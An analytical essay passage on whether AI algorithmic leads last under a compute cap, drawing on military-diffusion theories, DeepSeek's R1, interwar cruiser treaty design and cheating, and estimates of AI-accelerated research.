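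Most algorithmic advances belong in the table's top left cell. A better activation function, for example, costs almost nothing to adopt and threatens nobody's career. Military uses of AI can require much more reorganisation. Horowitz gives the example of systems that help commanders manage a battle, which would require new specialists and different promotion rules. A rival could therefore obtain a training method within months, but its armed forces could take years to make good use of it.

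The theory's weak point is measurement. Horowitz acknowledges that arguments about organisational culture can become circular, because it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. Gilli and Gilli had already disputed his measure of organisational capital in an exchange about suicide bombing that included *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

### Why stolen fighter designs weren't enough

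Gilli and Gilli argue that copying advanced weapons has become much harder, even with stolen designs, because the weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of code and the F-35 on 5.6 million. Each added component can interfere with others, and engineers learn to solve these problems mostly through experience.

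A state copying a rival's military technology needs what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity, meaning laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and knowledge from earlier projects. It also needs tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and can't fully write down. In a large project, thousands of people each hold a small part of this knowledge, so hiring one of them doesn't help much.

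They tested the argument by comparing two rising powers. One was Germany, which had little more than a decade of experience building warships when the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, a battleship with the firepower of two or three older ones. The German navy had known about the idea since 1903 without using it, and the admiral in charge had obstructed research on turbines. Even so, Germany caught up within three to five years, partly because the steelmaker Krupp could apply what it already knew to armour, and Germany's chemical industry could make better propellants. At Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

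China had much more help when it tried to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers had gained access to about 50 terabytes of data, including designs for US stealth fighters, and Chinese engineers had examined a stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia. But China's J-20 took about 20 years to enter service, as long as the F-22 had, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior. The small wings near its nose made it easier to detect, and China couldn't produce a good enough engine despite spending about $22 billion on the problem between 2010 and 2015. They cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20 and about $143 million for each F-22, so copying saved less than a third of the cost.

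Some of the difference between the German and Chinese cases may come from where the two countries started. Germany was already one of the most advanced industrial economies in 1906, whereas China in the 1990s was poor and had built combat aircraft only to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Gilli and Gilli give two other examples that partly answer this objection. Japan was a rich leader in high technology when it based its F-2 fighter on the American F-16, but the F-2 was no better than the F-16 and cost at least twice as much. In 2017, six years after the United States stopped making the F-22, the Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, even though the country already had the designs.

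Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in the same journal, in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (2019). The political scientist Robert Farley separately objected that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli answered in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that being second may count for little in a contest between stealth aircraft and radar. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

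Political scientists most often objected that a state with enough political will can succeed in copying. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that some skills take years to acquire however much a state wants them. China has since built more J-20s and developed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, but the defence website 19FortyFive still considers American aircraft much more mature in stealth and electronics. This fits Gilli and Gilli's argument, which was only that copying is slow.

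A language model is easier to copy than a fighter jet. Someone who steals a jet's design still has to build the aircraft, but stolen weights are the finished product. AI researchers can repeat many failed experiments the same day, while a failed flight test can destroy the plane and kill the pilot. Much of the know-how for a language model is also in the code.

But Gilli and Gilli's answer to Farley may apply to AI in direct contests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on many public tests but did far worse than them in the government hacking trials. Copying may bring a rival close to parity on ordinary work well before it does so in cyber operations.

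### Spreading a general technology

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that scholars pay too much attention to who invents a technology. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving and have uses throughout the economy. He finds that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread such technologies most widely. Their education systems and technical associations trained large numbers of competent engineers. In the 1980s, for example, Japan seemed about to overtake the United States because it led in several new industries, but American firms used computers more widely.

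In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces, using the case of electricity. They found that a general-purpose technology affects military power broadly, slowly and partly through the civilian economy, so it favours states with a strong industrial base in that technology. By this reasoning, a secret algorithm matters less than the number of engineers who can adapt ordinary AI to factories, hospitals and supply depots.

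Scholars who agree that adoption matters can still disagree about who is ahead. Ding wrote in 2023 that China was weak at spreading innovations and far from being a scientific superpower. Two years later, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States was chasing superintelligence and falling behind in putting existing AI to use. Ding's theory also assumes that AI will behave like earlier general-purpose technologies, which took decades to have their full effect.

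### How DeepSeek reproduced a reasoning model

Without OpenAI's recipe for o1, DeepSeek had to find its own method. According to DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1, its researchers began with V3, the general model they had just finished. They gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and used GRPO, their own version of reinforcement learning, to reward correct answers in the required format without showing the model how to reason. Its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it began writing long solutions and checking its work.

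The output of this experimental model, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read. To turn it into a product, the researchers first trained V3 on several thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning again. They used the resulting model to write about 600,000 examples of good reasoning, added 200,000 on other tasks, retrained V3 on all of them and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The final R1 scored 79.8% on the competition, against 79.2% for o1.

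The central idea is to take a good model and reward it for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. Other skilled teams quickly used it too. Alibaba released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, and Moonshot released one on the same day as R1. In January 2025, a group at Berkeley reproduced the effect in a simple number game for less than $30, using a model with 3 billion parameters. The method needed a capable model to start with, and when the group tried one with 0.5 billion parameters, it only guessed.

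Building that model was the expensive part. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that training R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000 and took about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 had taken. These figures leave out failed experiments. The paper describes two methods that didn't work well enough: scoring each step of the reasoning, and having the model search through a tree of possible answers.

V3 also took a great deal of engineering. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Its engineers wrote software that let the chips keep calculating while they exchanged data, and used less precise numbers for much of the arithmetic. Knowing how to do this is close to the practical knowledge that Gilli and Gilli describe, except that DeepSeek could publish it. In February 2025 the company released the code for several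 of these components, which other engineers could download and run.

Some of the knowledge was harder to transfer. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips, with help from Huawei's engineers. It couldn't complete a successful run and went back to Nvidia's chips for training. DeepSeek already knew its own methods, so the difficulty was making them work on different hardware.

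Of the five theories, Horowitz's fits R1 best. The new method was cheap, had obvious commercial value, and didn't disrupt DeepSeek, a company less than two years old whose main business was research. The large expense was V3, which DeepSeek had already built. Gilli and Gilli's idea of absorptive capacity helps explain who could copy o1 so quickly, since only companies with a strong base model and experienced engineers could. But their main prediction, that complexity makes copying slow, doesn't fit a gap of four months.

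Gerschenkron is partly right, since DeepSeek knew that the goal was possible, but it still had to run its own failed experiments. Waltz correctly predicts the attempt to reach it. R1 isn't evidence for or against Ding's theory, which concerns what an economy does with such models after they are built. Ding had called China a "fast follower" in AI a month before R1's release, in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024).

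R1 may also have been an unusually easy case because, as Amodei noted, companies were still spending little on reinforcement learning. A method that first required a very large training run would be harder to copy, even for a company that understood it completely.

### With hardware frozen

Under a cap, these theories differ most in how long they predict a state would take to start using an idea it had already learned. Suppose an idea takes three months to leak and efficiency triples each year. The leader's methods would be about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's if the rival's engineers could use the idea a month after it leaked, and about 12 times as efficient if they first needed two years of practice.

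Horowitz's theory predicts the short delay for most training methods, because a cap wouldn't make a method that needs little compute any harder to adopt. But if a method needed more compute than the smaller state was allowed, that state could no longer buy the extra chips, and only the leader could use the method for as long as the cap lasted. Organisation would matter more for all other methods, because a state could improve its position only by making better use of the chips it had. It might do this by moving chips quickly from commercial services to research, or by getting rival companies to share what they learned. The larger state wouldn't necessarily be better at this, just as the Royal Navy wasn't the best at using carriers.

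Gilli and Gilli's argument would become more relevant if a freeze changed the kind of progress researchers pursued. Engineers who can't get more chips have a stronger reason to write software that fits their existing ones closely, and DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's hardware suggests that such work doesn't transfer well. Suppose American methods improve threefold a year, with a twofold gain from ideas that work on any chip and a 1.5-fold gain from better use of American chips. If China copied all the ideas but got no more out of its own chips, the United States would gain a further 2.25-fold advantage after two years. That advantage couldn't keep growing for long. If training runs now get about 40% of the chips' theoretical performance, perfect software would raise that by a factor of 2.5 at most.

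Their argument also implies that states can lose knowledge they don't use. When the United States needed more Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, it had few records of the process it had used in the 1980s, and nearly all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. A per-run ceiling that lasted many years might similarly cause states to lose the skills needed for larger runs. A state that left the treaty would then take longer to benefit from its extra compute.

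Gerschenkron's latecomers gained by buying new equipment, which a strict freeze would prevent. A treaty that counted chips but allowed replacements would restore that advantage, and the state with the older chips, at present China, would gain more from it. Waltz's theory predicts that both governments would put more effort into copying each other's methods. A state that still couldn't keep up might look for a cheaper way to counter its rival's AI, as most navies did with carriers.

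On Ding's view, how well each economy used its AI would make the bigger difference. Suppose two states have equal hardware and can each run 10 million AI workers, but one finds useful work for 80% of them and the other for 40%. The first state gets twice as much out of the same chips. If models became three times as efficient each year, the second would need models about seven and a half months ahead of its rival's to catch up. The cap would prevent it from buying more chips instead, so it would have to train more engineers and reorganise its industries, which took decades with electricity and might take longer than the treaty lasted.

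## Cruiser design under the Washington Naval Treaty

The examples behind these theories mostly come from periods when states could build as many weapons as they could afford. Between 1922 and 1936, the five largest navies accepted limits on their ships and competed to get the most capability from each ton. Their cruisers are the closest historical case of states competing on quality under a limit on quantity. A cruiser was a fast warship, smaller than a battleship, that scouted for the main fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping.

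### What the 1922 treaty limited

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922. The United States and Japan had been planning large new fleets, and Britain, nearly bankrupt after the First World War, could no longer outbuild them.

The Washington Naval Treaty, published by the Foreign Office as *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio between the three largest navies was therefore 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore over 16 inches.

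The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. The Americans had proposed extending the capital-ship ratio to every type, but the British thought they needed 70 cruisers to police their empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval history blog, the dispute grew so heated that the delegates gave up on limiting numbers or total tonnage. They based the per-ship limits on Britain's Hawkins class, which was just under 10,000 tons and had 7.5-inch guns.

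### Why the definition of a ton mattered

A ship's displacement is its weight, which changes with what is on board. The American delegates objected to counting fuel because their ships had to cross the Pacific. If fuel counted, an American cruiser would have to give up guns or armour to carry it, while an Italian one that stayed in the Mediterranean would not.

The delegates therefore invented "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for war, with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The American cruiser Pensacola had a standard displacement of 9,100 tons but weighed about 11,500 fully loaded, so roughly 2,400 tons didn't count toward the treaty limit.

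Fuel did not count toward the treaty's 10,000-ton limit, so a designer could increase a cruiser's range by adding fuel, as long as the hull had room for it. The limit did cover guns, armour, engines and the hull itself, so a designer who made the hull 200 tons lighter could add 200 tons of armour.

Navies also looked for other weight to leave out. A commenter on the Naval Gazing article says the US Navy classed half the ammunition storage in one type of cruiser as an emergency reserve. The blog's author adds that navies kept the liquid layers of their torpedo protection dry most of the time so the liquid didn't count.

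Even honest governments could disagree about the figures. In *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones, and Naval Arms Limitation* (1991), the historian William Braisted writes that the British revealed in 1927 that they had listed their capital ships in "legend" tons, an older measure. In standard tons, those ships came to about 604,000, instead of the 580,000 on the treaty's list. The Americans thought they had agreed to 5:5:3, but found that the actual ratio was closer to 6:5:3.

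### The limit became the normal size

Within about a year of the conference, all five navies were preparing cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Most of the cruisers they had been building were smaller and had 6-inch guns. A 1931 essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute criticized the conference for creating a type that no navy could now do without, although nothing in the European navies' war experience justified it. Navies felt they needed these ships because the rules allowed no bigger cruisers and their rivals had them.

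A navy that preferred 7,000-ton cruisers had to expect them to meet 10,000-ton ships with heavier guns. The British would have preferred many small cruisers, but by 1927 the British Empire was building 13 of the large type. Braisted reports that Japan was building or planning eight, while the United States had authorised eight in 1924 and begun only two.

The treaty's cruiser limit was lower than the old maximum but higher than the size navies had recently been choosing. Some people at the time thought critics were blaming the treaty unfairly. A 1927 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past pointed out that older British cruisers had reached 14,600 tons and carried 9.2-inch guns, which the treaty ruled out. But navies had already stopped building such ships because they were too slow to catch light cruisers and too weak to fight battlecruisers.

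Countries with small allowances for capital ships had an extra reason to compete in cruisers. *Warships After Washington*, a Pen & Sword publisher's page for the naval historian John Jordan's books, describes France and Japan as using cruisers and submarines to make up for their inferiority in battleships. Money still limited what they could build. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the French navy asked for 21 treaty cruisers and got seven.

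### Four designs for the same limit

The table compares one class from each of four navies. The British figures are for the Kent class, the first group of County-class ships.

| Class | Built | Standard tons | Main guns | Side armour (inches) | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent (Britain) | 1924–1928 | Just under 10,000 | 8 × 8-inch | 1, but about 4 around the ammunition | 31.5 |
| Myōkō (Japan) | 1924–1929 | 11,633 | 10 × 7.9-inch | 4 | 35.5 |
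| Pensacola (US) | 1926–1930 | 9,100 | 10 × 8-inch | 2.5 to 4 | 32.5 |
| Zara (Italy) | 1929–1932 | 11,326 to 11,712 | 8 × 8-inch | 5.9 | 32 |

The Myōkō class was about 16% over the limit, and the Zara class was 13% to 17% over. The Kents were close to the limit when they entered service, but later refits added weight. A post on a model-making forum (SpurnWater71, 2019, in *New 1/350 kits from Trumpeter*) quotes the historian H. T. Lenton's estimate of about 10,600 tons for Kent, apparently after such a refit.

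American designers were so careful about the limit that Pensacola came out 900 tons below it. A Myōkō was therefore 2,500 tons, or 28%, heavier than a Pensacola, though both navies were supposed to be working to the same limit. The Japanese ship was faster and carried twelve torpedo tubes. Some of that was probably good engineering, but the extra tonnage would have helped any designer.

Italy's cruisers show how much of the competition consisted of trade-offs. The Trento class, begun in 1925, had engines of 150,000 horsepower and side armour less than 3 inches thick. One ship reached more than 35 knots on trials. For the Zara class, four years later, the Italians cut the engines to 95,000 horsepower, doubled the armour's thickness and kept the same guns. Neither class was simply better, and the Italian navy's leaders disagreed about which they wanted. Their next cruiser, Bolzano, went back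 to high speed and thin armour.

The Italians couldn't fit the Zara's armour into 10,000 tons even after giving up that speed, so they broke the limit. The treaty provided for no inspections, and each government reported its own ships' displacement. A foreign observer could measure a ship's length from a photograph, but also needed to know how deep it sat in the water to calculate its displacement. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30% by misreporting this depth.

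Navies sometimes had a chance to examine a rival's cruiser directly. In 1936, more than four years after the Zara-class cruiser Gorizia entered service, an explosion forced it into dock at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British found that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. Some later sources still repeated the declared figure. A recognition sheet from ONI, the US Navy's intelligence office, lists 10,000 tons for a ship whose dimensions and engines match the Zara class.

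### Putting a price on quality

In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships. The Americans proposed limiting themselves and the British to 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each. Britain planned to have at least 70, which would total about 600,000 tons. The Americans had few overseas bases, so they wanted large cruisers that could travel far. The British had bases all over the world and wanted more ships, most of them smaller. Both governments said they accepted parity, but they couldn't agree on how many small cruisers equalled one large one, and the conference failed. By February 1929 the United States had 33 cruisers built, under construction or authorised, 23 of them with 8-inch guns.

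Later that year, American officials suggested a formula, which they called the yardstick, that would adjust a cruiser's tonnage for its age and guns. According to Braisted, Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's main authority on arms limits, wanted to value a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because the smaller gun fired faster and was just as effective at normal battle ranges. He thought a cruiser would keep 60% of its value at the end of a 20-year life. The General Board, the navy's senior advisory body, put this at 50%.

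If the factors multiply, a new 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns counts as 7,000 × 0.96 = 6,720 tons. At the end of its life it counts as 4,032 tons by Jones's figure for age and 3,360 by the board's. The counted tonnage of a country with many old ships would therefore depend heavily on whose figure the negotiators chose. The Americans kept their values secret from the British during the talks. The US Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, later recalled that Jones had once dismissed the yardstick as camouflage.

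The yardstick helped restart negotiations, but the agreement the governments reached in London in April 1930 used ordinary categories. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, divides cruisers at a gun size of 6.1 inches. Those with larger guns became known as heavy cruisers.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, maximum number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
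| Heavy cruisers, total tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers, total tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |

The treaty also set an exchange rate between the two types. For each of its last three heavy cruisers that it gave up, the United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers. This made a ton of heavy cruiser worth about 1.5 tons of light cruiser. If the negotiators had used only Jones's value for guns, 10,000 tons of heavy cruiser would have been worth about 10,400 tons of light cruiser.

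The treaty's other figures suggest that the rate of 15,166 tons was set to make the American and British totals match, and it probably had little to do with the ships' relative fighting strength. If the United States gave up all three ships, it would have 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 143,500 + (3 × 15,166) = 188,998 tons of light ones. Its total would be 338,998 tons, two tons less than Britain's.

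The limits reduced British and American plans for heavy cruisers. Britain's First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that Britain would drop three planned ships and that the United States would complete no more than 15 by 1936, instead of the 23 it had planned (Papers Past, *Treaty Results*). By then some British experts already disliked the type. *Hybrid Cruisers*, a March 1931 report in Papers Past, cites the *Daily Telegraph* as saying that Britain would build no more of them, whatever the treaties allowed.

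### Moving to the next limit

Japan had nearly reached its limit for heavy cruisers, so it tried to build more powerful light cruisers. It began the Mogami class in 1931 and gave each ship fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest size the treaty allowed for a light cruiser. Japan declared the ships at 8,500 tons, but they displaced about 11,000, partly because the first ones had weak hulls that needed strengthening after trials. Across the four ships, Japan left about 10,000 tons undeclared, a tenth of its allowance for light cruisers.

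From 1939 Japan replaced each ship's fifteen guns with ten 8-inch guns. This was legal because the treaties had expired at the end of 1936. The change increased the number of Japanese heavy cruisers from 12 to 16 without building new ships. A reader commented on Naval Gazing that the original turrets' rings were already the size that 8-inch turrets needed, which suggests that the designers had planned the change from the start.

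Other navies responded with large light cruisers of their own. The American Brooklyn class had fifteen 6-inch guns and the British Southampton class had twelve. The first ships of both classes entered service in 1937, two years after Mogami.

The peace treaty of 1919 limited Germany's armoured ships to 10,000 tons but let them carry much larger guns than a treaty cruiser could. Germany built "pocket battleships" with 11-inch guns. A 1930 article in Papers Past reported that many naval experts thought the first of these had made the 8-inch cruiser obsolete, because it could outgun any cruiser and outrun almost any battleship. In December 1939, three British cruisers, one with 8-inch guns and two with 6-inch guns, fought the pocket battleship Graf Spee off South America. They took heavy damage, but Graf Spee had to shelter in Montevideo, and its captain scuttled it a few days later.

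The last of the naval treaties, signed by Britain, the United States and France in 1936, lowered the limits again. According to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, they agreed to start no new heavy cruisers before 1943 and to keep new light cruisers to 8,000 tons. Papers Past's *Smaller Cruisers*, a report from that February, estimated that the lower limit might save Britain £300,000 a ship. The parties also had to give each other four months' notice of each new ship, including its dimensions, guns, engine power and speed, but not its armour.

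Japan and Italy didn't sign the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936, so it allowed any party to go back to 10,000-ton cruisers if another country's cruisers threatened its security, whether or not that country had signed. The treaty also dropped the limits on total tonnage. *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (Naval Gazing, 2019) recounts that Japan had demanded equality in cruisers and smaller ships and left the talks when Britain and the United States refused to change the ratio. The system broke down because of the dispute over the ratio, not because one navy's breakthrough in design forced the others out.

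### Did better design change the balance?

For hulls, guns and armour, the answer seems to be no. Each navy could see roughly what its rivals had built and usually responded within a few years. For example, Italy's Zara class, which appeared in 1931, had much thicker armour than the American Pensacola. The US Navy's New Orleans class, which entered service from 1934, had side armour of up to 5 inches at about 10,000 tons. The Americans didn't need to copy the Italian ship, because they had unused weight that they could use for armour.

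Cheating may have mattered more than design skill. If all of Japan's heavy cruisers were as overweight as the Myōkō class, their true total was about 126,000 tons instead of 108,400. This would have raised Japan from 60% of the American allowance to 70%, the share its navy had wanted since 1921. But Naval Gazing argues that the treaties still restricted countries that cheated, since a rival that claims 10,000 tons and builds 12,000 is less dangerous than one that openly builds 20,000 and fits 10-inch guns.

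The balance also depended on how many ships each country chose to pay for. In 1930 Japan had more modern cruisers in service than the United States. Braisted thinks the London treaty helped the US Navy mainly by holding Japan back while the Americans caught up. Admiral William Pratt, who supported the treaty, had concluded that Congress wouldn't pay for a fleet large enough to reach 5:3 by 1936 in any case. *Warships after Washington*, History of War's review of Jordan's book, credits the Great Depression as much as the treaty with ending the cruiser race.

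According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, Jordan doesn't think the 1922 treaty was disastrous for any of the five countries, because it set a stable ratio between their fleets. Japan's economy was 18% as large as America's, yet the treaty allowed it 60% of the American tonnage in capital ships. An unlimited race would probably have left Japan much further behind, as happened in the 1940s.

The torpedo was the main exception. The treaties limited the size of a cruiser's guns but not the performance of its torpedoes. In the 1930s Japan secretly developed a torpedo that burned its fuel in pure oxygen instead of air. It could travel about 20 kilometres at nearly 50 knots, several times as far as American torpedoes at a similar speed. The US Navy had removed the torpedo tubes from its Pensacola-class cruisers by 1936. In the Battle of the Java Sea in February 1942, torpedoes from two Myōkō-class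 ships sank two Dutch cruisers. The Americans didn't appreciate how far the weapon could travel until well into the war.

Japan kept this lead for years because the improvement was inside the weapon and couldn't be photographed, and because nobody outside Japan saw it in use before the war. The torpedo is therefore better evidence than the ships for the view that one side can keep a private advantage under a cap. The advantage wasn't enough to win the war, though, once the United States was building far more ships than Japan.

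### How algorithms differ from warships

The 1922 cruiser rule limited each ship but not the number of ships, so it resembles a per-run ceiling on AI training. Its history suggests that developers would treat such a ceiling as the normal size for a serious training run and compete instead on the number of runs and on whatever the ceiling did not cover. Taking the comparison further requires several adjustments.

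A lead in algorithms can open much faster than a lead in ship design, because a developer can use a better training method in its next run. Japan took almost five years to build Myōkō, from October 1924 to July 1929, and Italy took a little over two to build Zara. Navies at the time expected to keep a cruiser for about 20 years. If a navy replaced a twentieth of its cruisers each year, a design that was 20% better would improve the whole cruiser fleet by only 1% a year.

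**Size.** The most overweight treaty cruisers in the table exceeded the limit by 17%. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer gains that much in less than two months, and a lead of five and a half months would cancel a hardware ratio of 5 to 3. Cheating and clever design changed a ship's strength by only a fraction, so the naval treaties could survive a good deal of both, whereas a treaty on chips would have to survive severalfold changes.

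A designer who wanted thicker armour on a 10,000-ton cruiser usually had to accept less speed or fewer guns, which kept the best designs close in overall capability. Many algorithmic improvements require no such trade-off, and each can build on the last.

Navies could count and photograph each other's ships and occasionally examine one in dock, but they still failed to detect ships that were 10% to 30% over the treaty limit. A training method can't be photographed, and tests of a finished model don't separate the method's contribution from that of the chips. Negotiators who tried to write an allowance for better algorithms into a treaty would face the yardstick problem again. The negotiators of 1929 couldn't agree on how to value guns and hulls that everyone could see, and published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by far more than Jones and the General Board did.

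If the British had found a full set of Zara's plans aboard Gorizia, they would still have needed years, a shipyard and some of their treaty tonnage to build a copy of the ship. A state that steals an AI training method or model needs no such construction. This is the strongest reason to expect AI leads to be shorter than naval leads, even though AI leads can open faster.

But much of this copying depends on seeing the rival's work. If governments under a cap kept their best models secret, a new method might stay hidden until a conflict, as Japan's torpedo did.

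## Whether a short lead lasts once AI does the research

A better AI model can help its developer build the next one, because models now write much of the code for AI research and help choose and interpret the experiments. A state a few months ahead might therefore use its lead to move further ahead without adding any chips. Naval competition was different, because building a better cruiser didn't make a navy much better at designing the next one.

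The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached this point and was not certain to. But AI can start helping to build its successors before then, while people still direct the work.

### When the loop speeds up

Suppose a state uses some of its chips to run 10,000 AI researchers. They find a way to run the same model with half the compute, so the same chips can run 20,000, and the larger group looks for the next improvement. They also find better training methods, so the next model can do research tasks that the last one couldn't. The state could do all of this without breaking a cap on chip stocks.

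Progress may not accelerate, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose researchers have put 100 years of work into making AI more efficient, and another 100 years of work doubles its efficiency. Doubling the total work again takes 200 more years of work, but the AI researchers are now twice as productive, so they finish in the time the previous 100 took and progress stays steady. They would need only two thirds of that time if efficiency had tripled, and a third longer if it had risen 1.5-fold. Progress therefore accelerates only if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles efficiency.

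Economists define the returns to research as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if returns are above 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli estimates returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. He gets 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. He compares this with earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

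| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of computing | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

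Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The threshold could also be higher than 1, because researchers need compute for experiments. If experiments matter as much as researchers and a freeze held the number of experiments constant, doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort only 1.4-fold. The threshold would then be 2, which is higher than any central value in the table.

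Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model but adds the condition that AI must take over new kinds of research task quickly enough, or the tasks that only people can do will hold up the rest. Under his central assumptions, AI that did half of all research tasks at no cost would multiply research effort by at most six. He thinks this condition is the easier one to meet. He calculates, from the time skilled people took on 96 software and research tasks, that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI automates about 60% of the research that still needs people. That length has doubled about every four months since 2023.

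He then ran 200,000 simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose and his data come from years when compute was growing.

### What acceleration does to a fixed lag

A follower that copies everything after a fixed lag stays behind by a constant ratio if progress is steady, but the ratio grows if progress accelerates. In the table below, two states have equal hardware, AI does all the research, and the follower reaches each level of efficiency seven months after the leader. The leader's first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The figures show how many times more efficient the leader is.

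| Months since the start | Returns of 0.8 | Returns of 1 | Returns of 1.07 | Returns of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 24 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 13 |

With returns of 0.8, the advantage shrinks even though AI does all the research. With Tadepalli's 1.07, it grows so slowly that two governments might not notice the change within two years. With 1.5, it reaches 13 in two years. The formula would make the leader's efficiency infinite after 29 months, so it must fail before then, and the later figures in that column are less reliable. Every value in the top row is within Tadepalli's range, so we can't tell from his data which column is closest to the truth.

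The leader's advantage stays constant only if the follower's lag shrinks as fast as progress speeds up. Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year, and progress then doubles in speed, so that efficiency rises ninefold a year. The advantage from a seven-month lead in methods would grow from the equivalent of 1.9 times the compute to 3.6 times. To keep it at 1.9, the follower would have to copy new methods in three and a half months.

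### What more chips add

The analysis so far has assumed that the two states have equal hardware. If one has more chips, it can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab's 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to the square root of the advantage. If the same rule held for whole countries, and each country pooled its chips, a 9-to-1 American advantage would make American research about three times as fast.

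This gives the US room to slow down. By Parrack's figures, an American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. Even without faster research, the US could also run about nine times as many AI workers as China, which he thinks is enough to put several AI defenders against each Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else.

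Distillation or theft could erase the American lead overnight, as Parrack warns. If a stolen model could do research, China could use it for that too, but would have fewer chips to run it on than the United States. Suppose the two sides are level after a theft, no more ideas leak, and China's algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If American research is 1.9 times as fast, American efficiency rises about eightfold a year, and would be 1.6 times China's after six months and 2.7 times after a year. Under a treaty that gave both sides equal hardware, the victim of a theft couldn't rebuild its lead this way.

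### How much research AI does now

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own. To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was.

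The estimate is weak evidence because Anthropic's own AI graded the company's use of AI, and Anthropic has published only totals. The estimate could also be too low, because Anthropic weights each category by the staff time it takes, so a task that Claude has almost completely taken over may count for very little. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators check such figures.

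Forecasts of when AI will do nearly all AI research differ by years. IFP, a US think tank, cites a simple model by the AI evaluator METR in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and thought nearly full automation was plausible by the end of 2027.

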